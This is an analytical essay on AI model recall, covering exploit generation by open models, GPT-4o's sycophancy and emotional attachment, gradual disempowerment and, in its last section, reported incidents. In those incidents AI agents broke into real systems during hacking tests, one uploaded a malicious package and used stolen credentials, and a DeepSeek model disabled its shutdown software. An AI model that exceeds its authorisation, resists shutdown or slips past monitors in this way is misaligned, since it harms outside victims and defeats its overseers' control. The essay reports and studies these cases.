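A patch protects only the people who have installed it. The convention is to keep a flaw's details private for about 45 days after a patch comes out, so users have time to update. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says the company normally waits several months, because some people update slowly.

Some systems take far longer to patch. In *a year to fix security*, a post about the spread of open models, the software engineer jyn argues that deploying the fix is the difficult part. A patched version of Linux doesn't help a power grid that runs on Windows Server 2012. An operator may also have to send someone to a site, or update machines in stages to avoid an outage.

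Patches also create a risk, since an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. This used to require expertise that few people had. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. It says its public models can also do this when their safeguards are off, though less often.

By the autumn an open-weight model could do the same kind of work. In a study published on 29 October 2026, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, adds that the researchers spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed. After the researchers notified Mozilla, it closed the remaining hole in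 its 27 October release.

Firefox was among the programs that had benefited most visibly from early access to Mythos. The head start let Mozilla remove hundreds of old flaws, but developers keep finding and fixing new ones, and each published fix can help attackers until users receive it. Software makers will therefore have to ship fixes faster from now on. A delay of a few months gives them time to reorganise, though six successful attacks suggest that Mozilla still had more to do.

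### When open models came near

Moonshot released Kimi K3 about three months after Mythos Preview came out. UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American testing bodies, jointly tested K3 on 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41.

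In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 also reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone gave it access, though the simulation had no active defenders. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

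Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about three weeks after that report, which had given readers in July reason to think that open models were still well short of Mythos Preview. In the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the models Glasswing was meant to prepare for "have now arrived". Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that on the same public test of Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Kumari also reports that a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known Chrome flaws into an attack for $20.40.

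Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if customers fear a cheaper open rival. However, its report suggests that its most celebrated model lost its lead in less than five months, which a company would have little reason to exaggerate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds that K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored zero on another of Anthropic's tests, where GLM-5.3 scored 4 per cent and Mythos 6 per cent. Anthropic therefore wasn't claiming that every open model had caught up.

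Independent tests broadly support the finding that GLM-5.3 is a capable attacker, but they place it further behind the leading models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security company Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate and slightly different assessment. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes another test, in which the model had to find flaws that Irregular had planted in open-source code. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined, GLM-5.3 was helped by code it remembered from training. It may therefore do worse on private software than on well-known projects.

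At its success rate in Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 would succeed in about 5 of 41 attempts, compared with an average of 20 for the best closed models in the joint test of K3. The two tests used different set-ups, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best model of April while newer closed models had moved ahead. The April level matters for defenders because it was the one they were preparing for.

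If Z.ai published the weights on schedule, around 28 August, the lag on this skill was 143 days, or 4.7 months. Selected defenders had exclusive access to Anthropic's models of this class for less time than that, because Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. On 22 May, Anthropic had written that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards for such a release. From June, the defenders' advantage depended on Fable 5's classifiers and on similar protections at other companies.

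### How much exposure remains

These dates give a rough value for the residual exposure, A − L. For a single, promptly reported open-source flaw, if the patch takes two weeks and users take another 45 days to install it, A is about two months. That is well within a five-month lag, so the head start was enough for this flaw.

The outlook is worse for all 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by late May. Maintainers had patched 75 in the first six weeks or so. At that pace they would need about ten and a half months to patch them all, and users would need another month and a half to update. That makes A 12 months and the exposure seven months. Maintainers will probably speed up as they process the early reports. But Anthropic expected its scans to find nearly 3,900 serious flaws, so 530 understates the work.

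Defenders need even longer to prepare for a biological attack. Amodei says only that it would take years, and Toner lists useful measures without saying how long they would take. The three years used in the table is an assumption, and the table uses the same five-month lag for every case.

| Case | A, months | L, months | A − L |
|---|---|---|---|
| One software flaw, reported promptly | 2 | 5 | None |
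| All 530 serious flaws reported by May 2026 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| A biological attack (A is assumed) | 36 | 5 | 31 |

Extending the lag by three months would cut exposure by almost half in the software case and by a tenth in the biological case. The reduction in the biological case could still be worth more, because a month of exposure to a possible epidemic may be much more dangerous than a month with unpatched software.

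In biology, A also depends on the defensive measure. A government could stockpile protective equipment or tighten the screening of DNA orders fairly soon, but a universal flu vaccine, which is also on Toner's list, might take many years. Each measure gives some protection once it is ready, so defenders with only five months should start with the quick ones.

Forecasting may give defenders more time than hosting does. Toner argues that the buffer for this threat began when OpenAI wrote, in early 2025, that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out about 16 months later. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and hacking tasks and refused none of the dangerous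 ones. Tests like these don't establish that a novice could produce a pathogen with the model's help. If one could, a society that acted on OpenAI's warning would have had about 16 months to prepare, roughly three times the usual lag between hosted and open models.

### What a host can see and stop

Attackers have used hosted models too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The group got into a few of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in September and spent about ten days investigating, banning the accounts and notifying affected organisations.

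The safeguards failed, since the attackers persuaded Claude to help and broke into some networks before anyone stopped them. But because Anthropic hosted the model, it could see what they were doing and whom they were targeting. Nobody could have provided this information if the attackers had run an open model on their own machines.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that hosting providers' logs deterred attackers. A hacker could open fake accounts and talk a hosted model into helping, but the provider logged everything, so a later investigation could expose the hacker's methods and targets. Saxe thinks this risk limited criminals' use of AI until GLM-5.2 removed it. He expects an underground market in open models, like those for malware and stolen passwords.

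His argument that being watched deters attackers is persuasive, but he gives no figures for how many it deterred. He also relies on reports that GLM-5.2 was nearly as good as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, whereas CAISI placed its hacking ability near that of the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.3 fits his description better. An attacker fully avoids being watched only by running an open model privately, because a cloud company that hosts the model may keep logs.

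Hosts can find and publish cases of misuse involving their own models, but someone running an open model privately leaves no such record. Hosted models could therefore make up most of the documented cases even if attackers used open ones more, so the small number of public cases involving open models is weak evidence that they are safe.

A banned attacker can return under a false name, as distillers do with thousands of accounts at a time, or move to an open model, where the host can no longer monitor them. A ban still delays the attacker and may cut off their access to the strongest model. Hosts can make it harder to return by checking identities. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of hacking.

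Hosts can also maintain refusals as an obstacle to misuse. SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking tests on Opus 4.7 because the model refused so many tasks. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against guarded Claude models. Hosting alone doesn't guarantee effective safeguards. The Next Web also reports that another nonprofit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers can fix these weaknesses, but until they do, a customer may get much the same help as from an open model.

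### The case for resilience

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that society should focus on withstanding attacks and recovering from them, wherever they come from. They note that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and think restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most. A policy that relies on controlling access then fails everywhere at once when somebody publishes an equivalent model or finds a cheaper way to train one. GLM-5.3's record supports their estimate of the delay.

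Past cases also support their view. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and improved how they issued patches. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that find bugs at a superhuman rate have been free to download for years, and defenders have benefited because they know their own systems best. The American government did try to restrict encryption software but later gave up, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

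Earlier bug-finding tools could find a flaw, but a skilled person still had to turn it into an attack. GLM-5.3 can do much of that work too, which weakens the comparison with those tools. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the earlier transition was painful, with teenagers able to bring down major websites, and they expect this one to be rough for schools, hospitals and power grids.

Kapoor and Narayanan object most strongly to government control. They are most wary of measures that restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies instead of attackers, and bypass normal lawmaking. The order that suspended Fable 5 in June did all three. A developer's choice to host its own model has far fewer of these drawbacks, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that holding back advanced systems might help in the short run. They call Glasswing important but insufficient.

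Hosting disadvantages smaller defenders, who are rarely on the list of trusted partners. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused its team's security requests, including a scan of the team's own software. Hugging Face had the same problem during a real attack. Saxe thinks it perverse to deny defenders a closely monitored model while attackers can download a capable one, and would accept wider access even if it sometimes helps attackers too.

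Exemptions can solve part of this. Anthropic lets verified security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards. But a small hospital may have no such professional, and giving everyone the same tools at the same time wouldn't help it much either. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch, according to The Next Web, that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The hospital gains more if its software vendors get the model first, provided their patches reach its machines.

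Resilience and delay therefore depend on each other more than the dispute between their supporters suggests. Five months is long enough for a company like Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws, but too short for institutions that take years to replace a computer system. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has so far done little to build resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. jyn wants grants for local governments and hospitals in particular, because the existing federal order is voluntary and unfunded.

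## Whether recall still works for harms that show late

People usually notice when criminals shut down a hospital's computers. It is harder to notice that a chatbot is slowly replacing someone's friends, or that a doctor has become worse at working without AI, and harder still to trace the change to one model. By the time somebody traces it, many people may depend on the model and rivals may have matched it.

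David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so much of daily life depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. A British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the worst problem with cars was dust from untarred roads, and nobody could then have predicted the later social harms with enough certainty to act on them.

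Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this, so he advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct without much expense or disruption. A developer can switch off a hosted model in hours, which seems to fit that advice. But the developer still has to find the mistake first, and by then the correction may be expensive or disruptive for the people who depend on the model.

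When harms show late, the recall time D is usually longer than the replacement lag L. A late recall can still be worth making, but its value depends on how many months of harm remain and on the substitution share s.

### GPT-4o from launch to retirement

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in May 2024, had one fault that showed within days and another that took far longer to recognise.

The quick case was the excessive flattery of April 2025. OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began returning to the previous version on Monday. The return took about 24 hours, so D was about five days.

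The update had passed OpenAI's tests, none of which measured flattery, and users who tried it before the full release liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released it. OpenAI suspects that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped make the model too agreeable. If so, users' liking for agreeable answers helped cause the fault and also made it harder to spot in the trial.

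Once everyone had the update, people could compare the model with the one they had used a week earlier. They couldn't make such a comparison for emotional attachment because it grew gradually with use. The rollback didn't address attachment either, since people could keep getting attached to the earlier GPT-4o it restored.

OpenAI had early signs of this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that outside testers of a humanlike voice mode told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when their work ended. In autumn 2024, researchers from OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed another 981 people for a month. They reported in March 2025 that the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested break reminders during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought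 the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users got no notice period, according to Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI releases. OpenAI intended the change as a product upgrade, but it could have served as a safety recall. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25 per cent less often than GPT-4o and was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance.

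Users protested immediately. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes one who wrote, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning." In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, cited in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. The day after the launch, Altman promised to bring the model back for paying subscribers. Within a week, according to VentureBeat, all of them had it again by default.

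The protests were evidence of the attachment that had worried OpenAI's researchers, but they also led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back. Not everyone who complained was dependent on the model, and some subscribers wanted it for creative work. Altman estimated that "way under" 1 per cent of users had an unhealthy relationship with the chatbot. OpenAI restored the model only for paying customers, so the August removal was final for everyone else.

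OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days after first removing it. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", but OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days. It said it was retiring the model because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day and newer models had improved in the ways its admirers wanted. It did not cite dependence. Some business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Other companies could still build products on it through the API, where OpenAI has scheduled its shutdown for 14 January 2027, 32 months after the launch.

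### Evidence of dependence and lost skills

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether a model's manner makes people attached to it. The researchers altered the internal workings of an open-weight Llama model to make versions that acted anywhere from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

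People who had a warm version of the AI felt sadder when the conversations ended than people who had a cold one, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also 6 points higher. Yet they enjoyed the warm versions less over time. The warm versions were rated 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

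The warm versions made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. After a month, participants who discussed emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. The trial is good evidence that a model's design can create attachment within a month, but not that the attachment harms the average user. It also provides little evidence about vulnerable people or people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

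*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, links longer use to emotional dependence (regression coefficient 0.10) and problematic use (0.04). *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes these links as small and notes that the earlier study had no group without a chatbot. Participants in the earlier study also chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round.

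Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed users for longer in *Living with AI Companions*, surveying 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to continue, and continued use went with lower well-being. Through continued use, one standard deviation more use at the start predicted well-being only 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Less time spent with other people accounted for most of the link between continued use and lower well-being. However, the researchers measured that time only in the second survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they already had little company. Heavy users were also less likely to return for that survey, and the researchers' statistical correction may not fully make up for this.

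The most discussed evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. After several centres introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections to this evidence: the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly.

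Short experiments also suggest that AI assistance can hurt people's later performance without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people practised fraction problems with or without AI. Once the AI was removed, those who had used it solved fewer problems and skipped more. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar result with logic puzzles, although participants chose whether to ask for help, and the weaker ones may have asked more. In that study, performance depended more on how much people had kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they asked. Neither experiment establishes that the loss lasts, as it would have to for a recall to be worthwhile.

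### How long detection takes

OpenAI and MIT began their four-week trial in the autumn of 2024 and published the results about six months later, in March 2025. Zhang and colleagues began their first survey in September 2024 and published in September 2026. At that pace, researchers who started on the day of a model's release would need about six months to detect effects that appear within a month, and about two years to detect effects that take a year. In practice they start later, because somebody first has to suspect a harm.

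The effects are also small on average, so a trial needs many people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, a simple trial needs about 4,400 people in each group. Kirk and colleagues could use fewer partly because they had measured everyone's health beforehand. Severe cases are even easier to miss. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to the chatbot, so a trial of 2,000 people would include about three of them.

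Rivals had matched GPT-4o long before any of this evidence appeared. Llama 3.1-405B came out in July 2024, so L is about two months for general ability. The first published finding on heavy users came in month 10.

The table applies the measure to GPT-4o's dates, with the invented values s = 0.4 and H = 24 months. The last column keeps the total at 24 units but assumes that monthly harm starts at zero and grows steadily, which is probably closer to how dependence builds up.

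| If a recall had taken effect in | Month | Averted, steady harm | Averted, growing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, when the study of heavy users came out | 10 | 8.4 | 11.9 |
| August 2025, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o | 15 | 5.4 | 8.8 |
| October 2025, when OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests | 17 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| February 2026, when GPT-4o left ChatGPT | 21 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

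On these numbers, a recall in March 2025 would have averted more than three times as much harm as one in February 2026. But the March evidence was weak, and OpenAI would have had to withdraw its most popular product because of a correlation. The break reminders were a much less disruptive response to the same evidence.

A host can detect late harms sooner by keeping a randomly chosen group on the old model for several months and comparing their well-being with everyone else's. It has more than enough users for this. Brief trials of what people like are no substitute, because they would show a warm model's appeal but miss the attachment that forms with repeated use. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the warm models had their greatest advantage in the first session, and people who had only one conversation were no keener on AI companionship a month later.

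### Whether users move to something similar

Most people use whatever model their app gives them. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model, hundreds of millions of people moved to GPT-5 without choosing it. A downloadable model of equal ability reaches far fewer people, because they have to find it and set it up, and it doesn't have their past conversations. If much of the harm comes from exposing everybody to one personality, withdrawing it removes much of the harm, and s is low.

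But heavily attached users have a strong reason to look for a similar companion, and many hosted products could supply one. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was already more than halfway from the unaltered Llama to the version that produced the most attachment. Any company that trains its models on what users like in the moment may end up with a design similar to GPT-4o's without copying it.

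The replacement can even come from the same company. OpenAI used complaints from users who liked GPT-4o to shape the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Responding to those complaints doesn't necessarily reproduce the harm. In October 2025, clinicians judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 42 per cent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in 507 difficult conversations about emotional reliance. But OpenAI decided which answers counted as undesired and published the comparison itself.

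The substitution share, s, therefore differs between users. Suppose half the harm falls on casual users, for whom s is 0.1, and half on attached users, for whom it is 0.8. The overall share is 0.45, close to the value in the table, but the recall prevents 90 per cent of the later harm to casual users and only 20 per cent of the later harm to attached ones. Attached users may also suffer from the withdrawal itself, which the measure doesn't count. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the model. Longer notice might soften the loss, but it lengthens D. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models in its API, with an exception for safety.

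### What the host can see

OpenAI could estimate how many people were becoming attached to ChatGPT because it held their conversations. Its estimate was 0.15 per cent of users, which Platformer calculated to be 1.2 million people a week. Outsiders could not have produced this estimate, and nobody could have if the same people had been running an open-weight model on their own computers. Some slow harms can therefore be detected only when the model is hosted.

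The company profits from the use it would have to investigate, and it decides which questions to ask and what to publish. OpenAI did publish its unflattering finding about heavy users. But it didn't add emotional reliance to its standard tests until October 2025, and outsiders can't tell whether its logs held better evidence before then. They also can't check the 0.15 per cent estimate. OpenAI warns that such estimates may change materially, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of the answers they graded.

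With access to a host's records, independent researchers could sooner link real usage to repeated surveys, if users consented, instead of relying on people's memories. They could also see sooner when a model changed. Zhang and colleagues could not find out whether Character.AI had altered its models during their study, so they couldn't separate the effect of long use from the effect of an update. In August 2025, paying users got GPT-4o back and others didn't. Researchers with the records could have compared how well-being changed among similar heavy users in each group, although people who pay may differ in other ways.

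These conversations are intimate, so access would need strict limits. Researchers might work inside the host's systems or receive only summary figures. Lawsuits may open the records before researchers get access. According to OpenAI, a court has combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. The plaintiffs may be able to demand internal documents.

Even a model's host can miss slow harms in its logs. OpenAI calls recognising risk that becomes clear only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge", because the signs can be spread over many ordinary messages. Lost skill may leave no sign in the logs, because it shows when a person works without the AI. If doctors become worse at colonoscopies without AI, for example, the hospital has the results and the model's host does not. Open weights also help research on slow harms. Kirk and colleagues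 needed them to adjust a model's warmth in small steps, which an ordinary customer of a hosted model can't do. The best way to detect slow harms may be to run experiments on open models and give outsiders access to hosted logs to check what happens in real use.

### Harms that no single model causes

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower and much larger harm in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture spreads through human minds. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement can make sense to the company or ministry that makes it, especially if competitors are doing the same. The changes also reinforce one another, as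 when companies that depend on AI use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour it. People could lose most of their influence without any model malfunctioning or trying to take power.

This is a theoretical argument, and its later steps are hard to test. People might keep control through votes and ownership, or use AI to defend their interests better than they can now. But if the argument is right, withdrawing one model would do very little to reduce the harm. Suppose ten companies sell equally good models with equal shares of the market, and one of them switches its model off. Its customers move to the other nine, and the same jobs and decisions stay with AI. The substitution share is close to 1 because the harm comes from replacing people, which any capable model can do, whereas GPT-4o's personality was at least partly specific to that model.

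Detection is also harder than with dependence, because no single host's logs cover the whole economy. The signs would appear in wages, tax revenues and the share of public decisions still made by people, but many other things affect those too. Even if every company withdrew its models at once, employers might no longer have staff who could do the work without AI. The colonoscopy study, if its finding is correct, is a small example of how that could happen.

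Governments could respond with rules about use, such as requiring that a person make certain decisions or that organisations keep enough trained staff to run a service without AI. These rules would apply to hosted and downloaded models alike. A few large hosts could make enforcement easier by reporting how customers use their models, but governments would have to directly inspect organisations that run open weights on their own machines.

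## Whether recall can remove a misaligned model

A misaligned disposition is a malfunction in one particular set of weights, so it stops operating if the developer switches off every copy of those weights. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, could happen without any model malfunctioning.

The replacement objection is therefore weaker for misalignment than for misuse. Customers who lose a misaligned model want another that does the same work, and almost none of them want the fault. An equally capable rival may not share it, because its developer used different data and training. That is why the invented example of a misaligned disposition used a substitution share, s, of only 0.1.

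The real share could be higher, because models from three companies showed a similar fault in 2026. Anthropic found that some Claude models kept pursuing a task even when this could harm outsiders. OpenAI held back a model partly because it was not good enough at staying within its authorisation. Chinese testers found that a DeepSeek model sometimes disabled the software meant to shut it down so that it could finish its work. All three companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks, and this may explain the fault. That explanation is unproven, and when Anthropic reviewed its own incidents, it could not find a single root cause, and the biased reasoning it had seen did not become more common during reinforcement learning.

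Even if models share a fault, some may show it much less often. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent. If customers moved from Mythos 5 to one of these models and the harm fell in proportion, s would be about 0.4. But Anthropic made all three, and a rival's model might do better or worse.

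Recall requires more than a low s. The developer must detect the disposition, decide to act, and still control every copy of the model. It must also keep the disposition out of any later model that learned from this one.

### Detecting the disposition

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills, and it later found a fourth case. In the tests, a model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

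Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, but the search missed some transcripts from models that also had internet access. In August it found the fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January. Anthropic had held the record of that attack for about seven months before anyone noticed it. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious.

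Understanding the incidents also took time. Anthropic first described them as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It later reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Anthropic now thinks the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

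The other models had somewhat different faults. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it lacked permission. An internal research model stopped once it realised that the systems were real, but this may have been luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

All of this is harder when models can recognise a test. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. The newer models took harmful actions in the recreated incident only after correctly stating that it was a simulation. They might be more careful in a real system, or they might convince themselves that it was also a simulation, as Mythos 5 apparently did. A test result can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

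Automatic monitoring helps, but it can miss the same fault. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The classifiers on Fable 5, the public version of the same model, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied closely. But Anthropic ran these tests after it knew what had gone wrong, which is easier than catching an unfamiliar fault.

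The table shows how late detection and a shared fault would change the invented example. In it, a replacement arrives in month 5, and harm is counted over 24 months. Detection in month 7 roughly matches how long the January incident went unnoticed.

| Recall takes effect | Harm averted if s = 0.1 | Harm averted if s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 21.1 | 15.4 |
| Month 7 | 15.3 | 10.2 |

Even the lowest figure is well above the 5.9 units in the misuse example, so recall can remain valuable against misalignment after a long delay, as long as the harm builds up gradually and the developer still controls the model.

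### Acting on the evidence

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after that disclosure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

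In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, Axios reported. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and restarted it on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

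During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted research environments. The agents found several, and OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut off internet access before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents take hundreds of actions without monitoring. OpenAI told both groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

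OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number does not measure how serious each case was, but it suggests that the break-in at Hugging Face was not an isolated accident.

In late September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) lists improvements mostly in professional work and efficiency. The article gives no test results for the faults that had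 stopped GPT-6.1, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI fixed them.

These cases show that a developer will sometimes stop, even though a pause helps its competitors. But they are weaker evidence for hosting than they appear. The Claude incidents happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release. OpenAI's pauses interrupted training, and GPT-6.1 never reached the public. A company that plans to publish its weights can do the same, because it has sole control of the model until publication. The harm also started inside the companies' own systems, so keeping the weights private did not prevent it.

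Hosting makes a difference when a developer discovers the fault after release. Mythos 5 is probably an example. Anthropic released it on 9 June and disclosed the PyPI incident on 30 July. If the test took place before the release, as such tests normally do, Anthropic was already supplying the model when it learned what the model had done. It still had the power to withdraw the model, restrict it or put better monitors around it. (The government's order in June had taken the same model offline because of a jailbreak, not this fault.)

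A company that can recall a model must still decide whether the evidence justifies a recall. Anthropic thinks this behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, because customers aren't telling the model to carry out a cyberattack, and its normal safeguards would add protection. If that is right, a full recall would deprive many people of a useful model to prevent a rare harm. But Anthropic sells the model and has already revised its first explanation of the incidents. It has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

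### Whether the developer still controls the model

A recall works only on copies the developer can reach. If a misaligned model copied its weights to somebody else's computer, switching off the original would leave the copy running. The copy would fully replace the original and have the same fault, so s would rise from a low value towards 1.

Nothing in Anthropic's review suggests that its models tried this. They worked alone and kept to their assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. On this evidence, the company could still have switched them off at any time, but nobody did so during the attacks, although each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

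Switching off a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. The 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package needed their own repairs, whatever Anthropic did with the model. If a model leaves working software on other people's machines, some of the harm can continue after D.

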